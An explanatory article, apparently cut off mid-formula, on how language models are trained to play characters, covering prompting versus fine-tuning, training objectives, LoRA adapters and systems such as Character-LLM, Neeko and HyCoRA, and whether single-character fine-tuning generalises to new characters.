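# Training language models to play any character a user describes, and the limits of fine-tuning on fixed characters

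## How a language model is made to play a character

A role-playing model is a large language model that answers as a particular character, who may be a historical figure, someone from a novel or game, or a person the user has just made up. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang et al., 2024), a survey of the field, lists chatbot companions, video games, personal assistants and digital copies of real people among the uses. Developers build such models in two ways. One is to train a model on the life and speech of a single character, such as Beethoven, so that it answers every question as Beethoven. The other is to train it on thousands of characters, each with a written description, so that it can play a new character from a description alone. Researchers often claim that training on a single character does not generalise, meaning that learning to play Beethoven does not help a model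 play Cleopatra.

### Many characters in one model

Both methods start from a pre-trained model. In pre-training, developers adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it predicts well how a text goes on. Formally, the model is a conditional probability distribution

$$P(w_{n+1}\mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$$

where $w_1 \ldots w_n$ is the text so far, cut into tokens (words or parts of words), and $w_{n+1}$ is the token that comes next. To write a reply, the software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

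The training text comes largely from the internet, and much of it is people talking, in novels, screenplays, interviews, biographies and forum threads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires some model of Barack Obama, and the same goes for invented people in a story. A pre-trained model has therefore already learned what a pirate sounds like, without further training.

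*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes ordinary chatbots as playing characters. A chatbot's developers put a hidden text before the user's first message. The text sets the scene like a playscript, describes the chatbot's part, and usually includes some sample dialogue. If the model has learned its training text well, the most plausible continuation is what someone who fits that description would say, so a different description produces a different character.

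Shanahan and colleagues describe the model as maintaining a superposition of characters, rather than settling on one at the outset. This superposition is a probability distribution over all the characters consistent with the conversation so far, and each further line narrows it. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the person has the chatbot generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well, because it had not chosen an object at the start. Similarly, a persona, which is often a single sentence, fits many possible characters, and a character profile (a longer description, with the character's history, temperament and manner of speech) rules most of them out.

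That argument concerned models that had only been pre-trained. Today's assistants have had further training, and Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argue that this training refines one of the many characters, which they call the Assistant. They are unsure how fully this explains the way assistants behave. There is decent evidence that assistants can still play the other characters. Anthropic has described an experiment in which researchers prompted three assistants with published weights (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to take on 275 character types, from editor to jester to ghost, and extracted a pattern of internal activity for each type. Because a type such as a jester is much vaguer than a particular person such as Beethoven, the experiment is better evidence that assistants can play many characters than that they play them accurately.

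The Assistant can also interfere with playing another character. *ArcANE* (2026), a benchmark for role-playing models, describes a widely reported failure in which a model gradually stops playing the character and gives generic answers, even though the description is still in its prompt. On Marks and colleagues' account, the model would be going back to playing the Assistant.

### Asking for a character and training for one

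The easiest way to make a language model play a character is to write the persona into the prompt, which requires no training. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024), another survey, called this the predominant approach at the time. The prompt can contain a description of the character, samples of the character's dialogue, or both.

Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The developer collects inputs with the responses the model should give, computes the probability the model assigns to each response, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. Repeating this over thousands of examples changes how the model answers, even on inputs outside the training set.

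Chen and colleagues rate both prompting and fine-tuning as highly effective. A prompt takes up room in the limited stretch of text that a model can process at once, and the developer pays for those tokens. They say fine-tuning needs new data and a new training run for every new persona, but this applies only when the developer trains for particular characters. Their survey also describes fine-tuning on varied characters and scenes to improve role-playing in general, which is attractive because a new character should need no new training run.

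Most systems that aim to play arbitrary characters combine prompting and training. They put a profile of the character in the prompt and train the model to use it. Prompting and training may even work through the same mechanism. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which both produced changes through the same internal representations of traits such as sycophancy.

### The task and the two training objectives

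Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCharacter*, give the task a compact definition. A user supplies a character profile $C$ and a message $x$, and the model has to produce the response $y$ that the character would give:

$$y = \arg\max_{y} P(y \mid x, C; \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. $P(y \mid x, C; \theta)$ is the probability that a model with those weights assigns to the response $y$, given the message and the profile, and $\arg\max$ picks out the response for which that probability is highest. (In practice the software draws tokens one at a time and only approximates this.)

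Fine-tuning then means looking for good values of $\theta$. For a single fixed character, $C_s$, the objective is

$$\theta_s = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)} \log P(y_i \mid x_i, C_s; \theta)$$

and for a model that should play anyone it is

$$\theta_g = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{(x_i,\,y_i,\,C_i)} \log P(y_i \mid x_i, C_i; \theta)$$

The index $i$ counts the training examples, so $x_i$ is the $i$-th message and $y_i$ the response that the developer wants for it. The sum adds up how well the model does over all examples. The logarithm is there because the probability of a long response is a product of many small numbers, one per token, and a logarithm turns the product into a sum:

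$$\log P(y_i \mid x_i, C_i; \theta) = \sum_t \log P(y_{i,t} \mid y_{i,1} \ldots y_{i,t-1}, x_i, C_i; \theta)$$

where $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of the response. Only the tokens of the response enter this sum. Wang and colleagues leave out the profile and the user's message when they compute the training loss, so the model learns to answer in the light of a profile and gets no practice in writing one.

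The two objectives differ only in the subscript on $C$. The first uses the same $C_s$ in every term, so the model can fit the data without using the profile, while $C_i$ in the second varies across examples. Wang and colleagues also assign each question to three randomly drawn characters, so the same $x$ appears with three different target responses, and only the profile in the input distinguishes them.

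Wang and colleagues call the first case in-domain and the second out-of-domain role-playing. The second formula does not guarantee that $\theta_g$ will work for a character outside the training set, because it too sums only over characters in that set. Only experiments can show whether it does. They speculate that training on enough varied characters, with rich profiles and good dialogue, would make it work.

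Neither objective requires the developer to change all of $\theta$. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the developer trains while the original model stays frozen, and the usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Suppose that one layer of the model multiplies its input $z$ by a large matrix $W_0$. LoRA leaves $W_0$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$h = W_0 z + B A z$$

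If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, which makes 65,536 numbers to train. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable weights for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and a threefold cut in training memory. *BaLoRA* (2026) explains that $B$ usually starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first, and that the developer can add $BA$ into $W_0$ after training, so the finished model runs no slower. The method is appealing for role-play because a developer can store one large model and add only a small file of weights for each character.

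### One question, two characters

One character in Wang and colleagues' data began as a one-sentence persona: "A writer who documents the impact and influence of the pioneer's work". A language model expanded the sentence into a profile, which reads roughly as follows.

> Eleanor Whitfield is a 42-year-old woman born in Portland, Oregon. She has rectangular glasses and wavy chestnut hair, which she often wears in a loose bun. She has spent two decades traveling around the United States. She is very inquisitive and has a deep respect for history.

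In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) asked a model they had trained to be Beethoven how to write a quick sort, a standard procedure for putting a list in order, in the programming language Python. The character apologised, said he did not understand the phrase and asked for an explanation. That is a good answer for a man who died in 1827, but it would be a poor one for Whitfield, who lives in the present and will at least have heard of Python. Someone with her interests might well start with who invented the procedure and when.

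How much code Whitfield should then produce depends on what the developer wants. Wang and colleagues intend their characters to be useful. When asked whether brain cells can move, one of them mentions the dusty books and scribbled notes all around, then explains the biology properly. By that standard, Whitfield should supply a working quick sort in her own voice. For Shao and colleagues, however, a historian who writes flawless code on request is no longer believable. The underlying model can write the procedure in either case, but the two projects train it differently on how far the profile should govern the answer.

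### What fidelity consists of

Fidelity, the match between the responses and the character, has several parts, and a model can get some right and others wrong. Knowledge is the most obvious part. A model playing Beethoven, for example, should know that his father taught him harshly. Style covers vocabulary, rhythm and tone. Personality shows in how the character reacts to what the user says, such as with temper or patience. Values are what the character wants and the standards it uses to judge a situation. Chen and colleagues class style and knowledge as superficial, and personality and thinking as deeper.

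Finally, the model must limit itself to what the character would know. A pre-trained model has learned far more than any one person could, and some of what the character shouldn't know appears in its answers. Shao and colleagues named this character hallucination and gave the example of an ancient Roman who starts coding when asked about Python. The limit can also change over a character's life. Chen and colleagues mention users who want the model to play Harry Potter at age five, which requires it to ignore nearly everything in the books about him.

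Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) stress in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* that an answer can state every fact about a character correctly and still differ from that character in temperament or style. *AdaMARP* (2026), a system for interactive stories, tests the whole portrayal by removing the names and checking whether the character is still recognisable.

Researchers divide these parts differently. Shao and colleagues score memorisation, values, personality, hallucination and stability over a long conversation, and count speaking style under personality. *PersonaArena* (2026) uses "character fidelity" only for accuracy of knowledge and behaviour, and scores stable personality and immersion under other headings. Fidelity scores from the two works therefore measure different things and cannot be compared directly.

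The scores mostly come from an LLM judge, a second language model that assesses the response against given criteria. Shao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 mark each quality from 1 to 7. For personality, the judge had to identify the traits on show, list the character's real traits from the profile, and compare the two before giving a mark. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o and a scale from 1 to 5. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters*, preferred questions with a right answer. Their judge reads a conversation and picks which of four characters is speaking. Judges are fast and cheap, but Li and colleagues warn that they overrate fluent answers that are out of character.

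### New questions, new characters, new users

A role-playing model may have to generalise to several kinds of novelty. The mildest is a new question to a character from the training data, which Shao and colleagues tested by asking each of their trained characters more than a hundred questions. Lu and colleagues tested generalisation to new characters by keeping 100 roles out of the training set. Li, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory*, tested generalisation to new kinds of user. They trained models on conversations with users whose personas were in English, then tested them with users from German, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Korean backgrounds. They treat each such difference between training data and later use as a distribution shift, and they include changes in the structure of the conversation, such as when a model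 trained on four turns has to manage eight.

The claim that character-specific fine-tuning does not generalise is about new characters. A test that only uses new questions for a model fine-tuned to play Beethoven cannot confirm or refute it, because success with new questions for a character the model was trained on is no evidence that it can play a new character.

A character counts as seen if it appeared in the role-play training data and as unseen if it did not, but an unseen character is not always new to the model. Sherlock Holmes may be unseen and still appear thousands of times in the pre-training text, in which case the model can fill gaps in his profile from parametric knowledge, meaning what its weights already hold. It cannot do this for Eleanor Whitfield, because there is nothing to know about her beyond her profile.

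## One model for each character: Character-LLM

The Beethoven who did not understand the question about Python comes from Character-LLM, a system Shao and colleagues built in 2023. They thought a paragraph of instructions was too little to describe a person. Because people's experiences shape their personalities, they wanted a model to learn from a character's experiences instead. They had GPT-3.5 write scenes from each character's life, then trained a separate model for each character on those scenes.

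### From a Wikipedia page to a script

Character-LLM uses the character's Wikipedia page as the profile. It gives GPT-3.5 one passage at a time, covering some period of the character's life, and asks it to imagine 20 scenes that could have taken place then. At this stage GPT-3.5 writes only an outline of each scene, with its type (chat, debate, discussion or speech), its location, and a line or two of background.

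GPT-3.5 then expands each outline into a script, using a second prompt that includes the same passage of the profile. The script gives thoughts only to the main character, which keeps it to a single point of view, but all the characters can speak. One script is set in the Beethoven family home. Its background, taken from Wikipedia, mentions that a teacher named Pfeiffer dragged the boy from his bed to the keyboard for late-night lessons. In the script, the young Beethoven wonders whether his father wants a child prodigy for his son's benefit or his own.

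The lessons came from Wikipedia, but GPT-3.5 invented the thoughts. Shao and colleagues tied each script to a passage of the profile so that GPT-3.5 would invent less, but an encyclopedia seldom records what people said to each other, so most of the dialogue is fiction. In another script, Beethoven and Haydn quarrel in a dimly lit room in Vienna over how to play a piece, and Haydn eventually calls Beethoven a true genius. The model trained on these scripts cannot distinguish the documented parts from the invented ones.

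The prompt sets a minimum of 1,200 words per scene, but the scenes GPT-3.5 wrote average about 470 words and 13 turns. Each character still has about 1,600 scenes and 754,000 words on average.

| Character | Scenes | Words | Interview questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleopatra VII | 1,400 | 723,000 | 148 |
| Lord Voldemort | 1,400 | 599,000 | 132 |
| Spartacus | 1,400 | 646,000 | 144 |
| Hermione Granger | 1,500 | 628,000 | 173 |
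| Isaac Newton | 1,600 | 772,000 | 145 |
| Julius Caesar | 1,600 | 820,000 | 142 |
| Ludwig van Beethoven | 1,600 | 663,000 | 132 |
| Socrates | 1,600 | 896,000 | 144 |
| Martin Luther King | 2,200 | 1,038,000 | 147 |

### Training, and overfitting on purpose

Shao and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA 7B, a model with seven billion weights, on each character's scenes. They used separate models because they feared that one character's knowledge would appear in another's answers. They say that preliminary experiments supported this choice, but give no figures. Nine characters therefore need nine complete models, and later systems tried to reduce the storage this requires.

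Each training example opens with a short instruction to act like the named character, using that character's tone, manner and vocabulary. The location and situation of the scene come next, followed by the script. The prompt for the finished model has the same form and contains no character profile, so any facts about Beethoven that the scene doesn't supply have to come from the model's weights.

Training makes ten passes, or epochs, over all the scenes. With 1,600 scenes and 64 per step, that comes to about 250 weight updates, which take about an hour on eight A100 data-centre chips. Shao and colleagues then chose by hand between the versions saved after five and ten epochs, using ten questions they had set aside.

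Training for ten passes over so little text is likely to cause overfitting, in which a model gets better at reproducing its training examples and worse at predicting new text of the same kind. Two common safeguards are dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step, and stopping when perplexity on held-out text begins to rise. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a lower value means better prediction. Shao and colleagues left dropout off and let the perplexity rise because the overfitted models generated better text in preliminary experiments.

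Later research found the same effect outside role-play. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained several models for 20 epochs on 2,000 short passages of fiction, until the training loss was almost zero. People then compared the models' continuations of news, encyclopedia and fiction texts with the originals. For TinyLlama, a small model, the share of longer continuations that people found at least as good as the original rose from 4.9% to about 34%. But prediction got much worse, with the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B on those texts rising from 13 to 103.

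Carlsson and colleagues explain both results by how sharply the overfitted models concentrate probability. On average, the 8B model gave its most likely next token a probability of 48% before the extra training and 74% after it. Such a model has a high loss whenever the real text continues differently, but it is much less likely to get stuck in repetitive loops. The overfitted model seldom reproduced its training passages. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) traced the effect to the model's final layer and found that the extra training also changes which tokens rank highest.

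Carlsson and colleagues always took the most probable token, and Shao and colleagues came close to this by sampling at a temperature of 0.2. The same mechanism may therefore have improved Character-LLM's writing, though nobody has checked. Even if it did, we still wouldn't know whether a model overfitted to Beethoven can play anyone else.

### Protective scenes

A model trained on scenes from Beethoven's life can still use what LLaMA learned about programming. Shao and colleagues therefore added fewer than 100 "protective scenes" for each character. In these, a randomly named stranger tries to coax the character into talking about people the character never knew or things that did not exist at the time. The character responds with ignorance and confusion, or with anger if that suits the character.

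Shao and colleagues illustrate the effect of the protective scenes with a request for a quick sort in Python. Alpaca 7B, a general assistant also built on LLaMA 7B, wrote about code when prompted to be Beethoven. A model trained on well over a thousand scenes from Beethoven's life, but without the protective scenes, also answered the question. The trained model asked what the phrase meant only when the protective scenes were included. ChatGPT, with a profile in its prompt, said it did not know Python but then compared sorting algorithms with arranging notes in a piece of music. Shao and colleagues argue from this example and give no error rate over many questions for the models with and without protective scenes.

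The models also refused provocations that were not in the training data, though not reliably. The trained Voldemort correctly said he had never been on a plane. But when asked for his favourite film, he named *The Wizard of Oz* and said he loved the scene in which the girl clicks her heels because it reminded him of his own journey to find his true home.

Shao and colleagues describe the protective scenes as training the model to forget, but a more recent experiment suggests that the model keeps the knowledge. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 15 historical personas, with 300 questions and answers for each. They then used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), training raised the score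 by only 0.05 for false statements that the persona would have believed.

The models' behaviour supported the same conclusion. When the researchers asked a model whether it was sure of one of those false beliefs it had asserted in character, it stood by the claim only 14% of the time. It often retracted the claim while staying in character. Sturgeon and colleagues trained small adapters on a much larger model and used no protective scenes, so the result does not apply directly to Character-LLM. But it makes it more likely that the trained Beethoven has learned to profess ignorance of Python while LLaMA's knowledge of the language remains in the weights.

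Protective scenes do not deal with limits on knowledge that change from scene to scene. A character should not know what somebody whispered in the next room, even if the words appear in the model's prompt. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote 480 such scenes, each with a twin that differed only in the hidden fact, to measure how often models would mention a fact by guessing. Across 11 models with published weights, characters used speech they could not hear 72 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. Most of the models could correctly say what the character perceived, but still used what it had not perceived. Five of six proprietary models rarely made this mistake. Leaving the hidden material out of the prompt prevented it. That is easy to do for a conversation in another room, but impossible for what a model learned in pre-training.

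### The interviews

Shao and colleagues tested their models by interviewing them. ChatGPT wrote the questions, and the researchers checked the questions for one character by hand. Of the 1,307 questions, 857 were asked individually and 450 were part of longer interviews, in which ChatGPT played a curious visitor and pressed for details whenever the character was evasive. The researchers compared their models with Alpaca 7B, Vicuna 7B (another assistant built on LLaMA 7B) and ChatGPT, all prompted with a description of the character.

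GPT-3.5 then marked the answers on the five qualities, from memorisation to stability. The trained models beat Alpaca and Vicuna on every quality except values, where they did poorly, and came close to ChatGPT, a much larger model. Shao and colleagues suspect that their models' shorter answers were to blame for the low values score, since a brief reply gives a judge little evidence of what a character cares about. If so, the judge was partly marking length, which may have affected the other scores too. The low score could also be due to the scripts, which contain GPT-3.5's guesses about the character's motives, but the test cannot separate the two explanations.

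GPT-3.5 wrote the training scripts and the test questions, conducted the long interviews and scored the answers. It was also one of the models tested, as ChatGPT. A model trained on GPT-3.5's portrayal of Beethoven could score well because its answers match how the judge would also portray him. Shao and colleagues used case studies instead of human scoring, arguing that few readers know these characters well enough to judge the answers.

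In one of those case studies, the trained Beethoven gives a vivid but partly false answer about his parents. He describes a harsh father who beat him for mistakes, and a gentle mother who helped him in his early years in Vienna, where she worked as a seamstress. Shao and colleagues present the answer as closer to real human memory than the prompted models' replies. But Beethoven's mother died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he settled in Vienna. Training on scenes full of invented detail teaches a model to supply detail, whether or not it is true.

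Work with newer models supports the narrower conclusion that training on a character adds something to prompting. Sturgeon and colleagues had a judge rate how well answers to open-ended questions fit the character, on a scale from 0 to 100. Answers averaged 59 with prompting alone and 87 with fine-tuning, though prompting was enough for the model to give the right name and biography every time. *Open Character Training* (2025), which trained three models on 11 personas using a more elaborate method, also found the trained characters more robust than prompted ones.

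Character-LLM's models were trained on scenes from a character's life, and they performed well in interviews, a situation new to them. But each model was tested only on the character it had been trained to play. Shao and colleagues report no trial in which Beethoven's model was given Cleopatra's profile.

### Why a constant profile can go unread

There is a theoretical reason to expect trouble with new characters, and it follows from the objective for a single character. Suppose one model reads the profile and assigns the response the probability $P(y\mid x, C)$. A second model ignores the profile and has simply absorbed the character into its weights:

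$$Q(y\mid x) = P(y\mid x, C_s)$$

where $C_s$ is the one profile in the training data. For every training example the two models assign the response the same probability, so they have the same loss. Training cannot favour the one that reads, and neither can any test that keeps the same character. The two differ only when someone changes the profile: the first model changes its answer and the second goes on being Beethoven. Character-LLM is a more extreme case, since its prompt has no profile to read.

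A toy example shows how this changes with more characters. It is a simplification: there are $N$ equally frequent characters, a single question, and a different fixed answer for each character. A model that reads the profile can give the right answer a probability of 1, at a loss of zero. A model that ignores it has to divide its probability among all $N$ answers. If it gives answer $k$ the probability $q_k$, its average loss is

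$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \ln q_k \;\geq\; \ln N$$

and it reaches the minimum by giving each answer $1/N$. Ignoring the profile therefore costs $\ln N$ per answer, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. With one character the cost is 0. It is 0.69 for two characters and 4.6 for a hundred. Only from the second character onwards does training put any pressure on the model to look at the profile.

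Real data weaken the pressure to use the profile. The profile makes no difference when characters would give the same answer, as they often would to a question like "What is seven times eight?" Other questions, such as "How did your father teach you the piano?", reveal which character is being addressed. The added loss of 4.6 nats is also a total for the whole answer, because once the first few words have revealed the speaker, the model can predict the rest from them. Over an answer of 50 tokens, that averages 0.09 nats per token, compared with about 2.6 nats per token for Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary text, based on the perplexity of 13 that Carlsson and colleagues measured.

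Because so little depends on each token, a model can do fairly well with safe phrases that would suit any character. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) describes one such case, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general assistant, received a detailed profile of a character called Selene Orrick. It wrote a fluent continuation that suited the scene but contained hardly anything specific to her. The paper attributes this to the model's training, which had never explicitly rewarded using the profile.

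None of these studies tested how well a model trained with a constant profile uses new ones. The nearest evidence is about other kinds of context. *Context-dependent Instruction Tuning for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) reports that a dialogue model trained with a fixed set of generic instructions did barely better than one trained without instructions, while instructions written for each conversation helped considerably. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* found that models trained with supporting text in the prompt rely more on that text and less on knowledge stored in their parameters.

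Training can even reduce a model's use of its prompt. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts that contradicted what the models had learned in pre-training. As instruction tuning went on, the models at first relied more on the prompt, as expected, and then less. This happened with the Llama, Mistral and Pythia families and on three common datasets. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) attributes the decline to training examples whose answers the model had already learned, because these strengthen its reliance on its weights. Much of Character-LLM's data may be of that kind, since LLaMA's pre-training data surely included text about Beethoven and Caesar.

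### A name in place of a description

Training on more characters does not by itself guarantee that a model learns to use descriptions. Suppose Shao and colleagues had trained a single model on all nine characters, with the full profile in every prompt. Ignoring the profile would then increase the training loss, but the model could avoid the entire increase by using only the name. Telling nine characters apart takes about 3.2 bits of information ($\log_2 9$), which a name such as "Beethoven" supplies. The model could memorise how each named character speaks and ignore the rest of the profile. On those nine characters, it would perform exactly like a model that used the full description, but it would have no memorised manner of speaking for a new character such as Eleanor Whitfield.

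Researchers can test for this shortcut by removing the names. In *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, Peng and Chen (2026) replaced the character's name in the prompt with a neutral label and kept the rest of the description. GPT-4o's average character-consistency score, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 2.88 to 2.79, with the clearest drop in how the character behaves. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell slightly, within the range of chance, and Llama 3.1 405B's average did not fall. These large general models had no special role-play training, so the result shows only that a name can account for some of the performance. It might account for far more in a small model trained on nine famous people.

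The shortcut becomes less useful as the number of characters grows, because the model has more links to memorise. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) shows the same trade-off in very small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, trained on simple statistical tasks such as linear regression. The networks behaved as if they had memorised the training tasks when there were few distinct ones, but worked out each new task from the examples in their input when there were more.

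The length of training matters too. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) gives a mathematical theory in which a network with enough tasks first learns the general method and later replaces it with a specialised one. The more varied the tasks, the later the switch. If language models learn characters in a similar way, training for ten epochs on a small cast is about the worst way to get generalisation. The theory does not predict how many characters would be enough for a model already trained on much of the internet.

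### What the model could do before

Training a model on one character neither rewards it for using profiles nor directly penalizes it for doing so. If using a profile and ignoring it give the same loss, a model that could follow a description before this training may keep that ability, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

Narrow training often leaves broad abilities in place, and can even bring them out. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared the base Llama-2-7B model with a version trained on a wide range of instructions. A judge preferred the base model's answers 2.4% of the time. Training the base model on responses alone, without the instructions, raised this to 43.3%. Training it instead only to write poems from their titles raised it to 22.9%, and the resulting model wrote ordinary recipes and biographies when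 asked. It kept to verse only when the request resembled its training data.

By analogy, a model trained to be Beethoven might play Cleopatra quite well if the prompt asked for her clearly. The analogy is uncertain for two reasons. A model trained on chess games won only 2.1% of comparisons, so training on narrow data doesn't always bring out broader abilities. Also, a model trained on poems learns to fit each poem to its title, whereas a model trained on Beethoven's scenes always plays the same character. But the location and situation in Character-LLM's prompts vary, so the model gets some practice in fitting its answers to a description, though only of the scene.

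An ability can also seem lost when it is only hidden. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, asked models to retrieve a sentence buried in a long text. After instruction tuning, most did worse when the prompt used the standard formatting that marks who is speaking, but the errors largely went away without it. The models could still find the sentence, but had learned to pay less attention to text marked as the user's. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on a single character may similarly only select a character the model already contains. This fits their finding that the internal representation of truth hardly changed. Other traits can spread, however. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they did when trained characters gave advice in unrelated fields.

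Even so, researchers often state the loss of generality as a fact. Peng and Chen write that role-playing models fine-tuned on particular characters generalise poorly across roles. They give this as a reason for using prompts, but their experiments do not include a fine-tuned model.

In *Crafting Customisable Characters with LLMs*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) later tested a version of Character-LLM, which they label CharacterLLM-7B, on playing other people. They gave it a paragraph about each of 68 invented characters. An automatic judge gave it an average score of 4.84 out of 7, against 4.95 for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a general assistant. Human raters scored the two almost equally, at 4.36 and 4.35. On a separate set of 100 characters, a judge picking the speaker from four candidates was right 74% of the time for CharacterLLM-7B and 63% for the assistant.

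Random guessing would give 25%, so the model evidently did not answer as the same historical figure every time. But Yang and colleagues do not say which of the nine models they used, and LLaMA 3 is a different, newer base model. To find out what a model loses when it is trained on one character, they would have needed to give the same descriptions to LLaMA 7B before and after training it to play Beethoven.

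## Several characters in one model: Neeko and HyCoRA

Character-LLM stores a complete copy of the model for every character. Llama 2 7B, the successor to the model used in Character-LLM, has about 6.74 billion weights, which take up 13.5 GB at two bytes each. Nine characters would need 121 GB and a thousand would need 13.5 TB, although the copies would differ only in what they had learned from a few megabytes of scenes.

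Two later systems keep one frozen model and add a small set of weights, called an adapter, for each character. *Neeko* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate adapter for each one. *HyCoRA* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shares half of the adapter among all the characters and uses a small network to generate the other half for each character.

### What an adapter costs

Yu and colleagues report 4.2 million trainable weights for a rank-8 adapter on Llama 2 7B. At 65,536 weights for each 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, that is what adapting two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers would give:

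$$2 \times 32 \times 65{,}536 = 4{,}194{,}304$$

Neeko uses rank 4 for each character, so each character adds about 2.1 million weights, or 4 MB at two bytes each. The full model is about 3,200 times larger. A thousand characters would add about 4 GB to a single 13.5 GB model.

Yu and colleagues also measured the total storage and the training time on one A100 chip.

| Method | Storage | Training time |
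|---|---|---|
| Character-LLM, one model per character | 107.84 GB | 48.55 hours |
| One adapter shared by all characters | 13.49 GB | 1.72 hours |
| Neeko, one adapter block per character | 13.55 GB | 2.01 hours |

The figure for Character-LLM is exactly eight copies of a 13.48 GB model. The training times are harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues say that every method trained for ten epochs, but the 1,570 batches of eight examples they list for Neeko would cover eight characters' scenes only once. If Neeko trained on only those batches, much of the time saved came from training for fewer epochs.

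### How Neeko assigns, chooses and adds characters

Neeko starts with an ordinary adapter of rank 32 and cuts it into eight blocks of rank 4, one for each character. The matrix $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows. The first character gets the first four columns and the first four rows, the next character gets the next four of each, and so on. The whole adapter is then the sum of the blocks:

$$BA = \sum_{k=1}^{8} B_k A_k$$

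Training on Beethoven's scenes changes only Beethoven's $B_k$ and $A_k$, so it cannot damage what the model has learned about Caesar. When the model plays character $k$, it uses that character's block alone (leaving out a constant scaling factor):

$$h = W_0 z + B_k A_k z$$

A component called the gate decides which block to use. A separate text encoder first turns each character's profile into a vector $e_k$. It does the same with the user's request, and the software looks for the most similar profile, so a user can ask for the evil wizard in *Harry Potter* without naming Voldemort. The gate then multiplies the chosen vector by a trained matrix $W_G$ and converts the result into eight positive weights that add up to 1:

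$$w_k = \mathrm{softmax}(W_G\, e_k)$$

The block with the largest weight becomes active. Yu and colleagues found that the gate selected the correct block every time for the characters it was trained on, though it only had to distinguish a few very different people.

Neeko has two ways to add a character. In expansion, the developer adds a ninth block and trains it on the new character's scenes, along with the gate, while the existing blocks stay frozen. In fusion, there is no new training. The gate reads the new character's profile and mixes the existing blocks in proportion to its weights:

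$$h = W_0 z + \sum_{k=1}^{8} w_{jk}\, B_k A_k z$$

where $w_{jk}$ is the weight that new character $j$ gives to block $k$. For Eleanor Whitfield, the invented historian, the mixture might be mostly Hermione Granger with some Isaac Newton. But the profile affects the adapter only through eight numbers that add up to 1, and these cannot record that Whitfield was born in Portland or wears her hair in a loose bun. The model would have to get such details from its prompt.

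Yu and colleagues tested Neeko on the Character-LLM interviews, with GPT-3.5 scoring seven qualities from 1 to 7. Neeko averaged 5.61, against 5.62 for Character-LLM, 5.59 for GPT-3.5 with a prompt and 5.54 for an adapter shared by all the characters. With ChatGLM as the base model, Neeko scored 5.74 and the shared adapter 5.65. In a harder test, where the user asked for a different character in each round of a five-round conversation, Neeko scored 5.87 and the shared adapter 5.83. Neeko matches Character-LLM with about an eighth of the storage. The evidence that separate blocks work better than a shared adapter is much weaker, because the two differ by less than a tenth of a point in each test.

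### HyCoRA: half shared, half generated

Yang and colleagues object to both kinds of adapter. They argue that a shared adapter blurs the differences between characters, while a separate adapter has only one character's data to learn from and must learn what all characters have in common from scratch. HyCoRA therefore splits the adapter between its two matrices:

$$h = W_0 z + \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B_{\text{shared}}\, A_{c}\, z$$

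Here $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a constant. Every character uses the same $B_{\text{shared}}$, which the developer trains in the usual way. Each character $c$ also has its own matrix $A_c$. A hypernetwork (a network that outputs another network's weights) generates $A_c$ when needed, so the system does not store it.

The hypernetwork takes one number identifying the character and another identifying the layer of the language model. It looks up a trained vector for each, joins the two vectors, passes them through a few small layers and outputs all the entries of $A_c$. Because every character's data trains the same hypernetwork, a character with few examples can benefit from the other characters' data.

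The final step produces the entries of $A_c$, of which there are 32,768 at a rank of 8 and a width of 4,096. Producing them from 512 internal values (an illustrative figure) with a single matrix would take 16.8 million weights. Yang and colleagues replace this matrix with a product of two thin ones, as LoRA does. With a bottleneck of 16 values between them, the two matrices would need only about 530,000 weights.

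HyCoRA also adds a contrastive term to the training loss, to keep the characters' vectors apart. For each example $i$ in a batch, the system computes a vector $u_i$ from the character's entry in the hypernetwork and a vector $v_i$ from the language model's internal state at the end of the response. The term is

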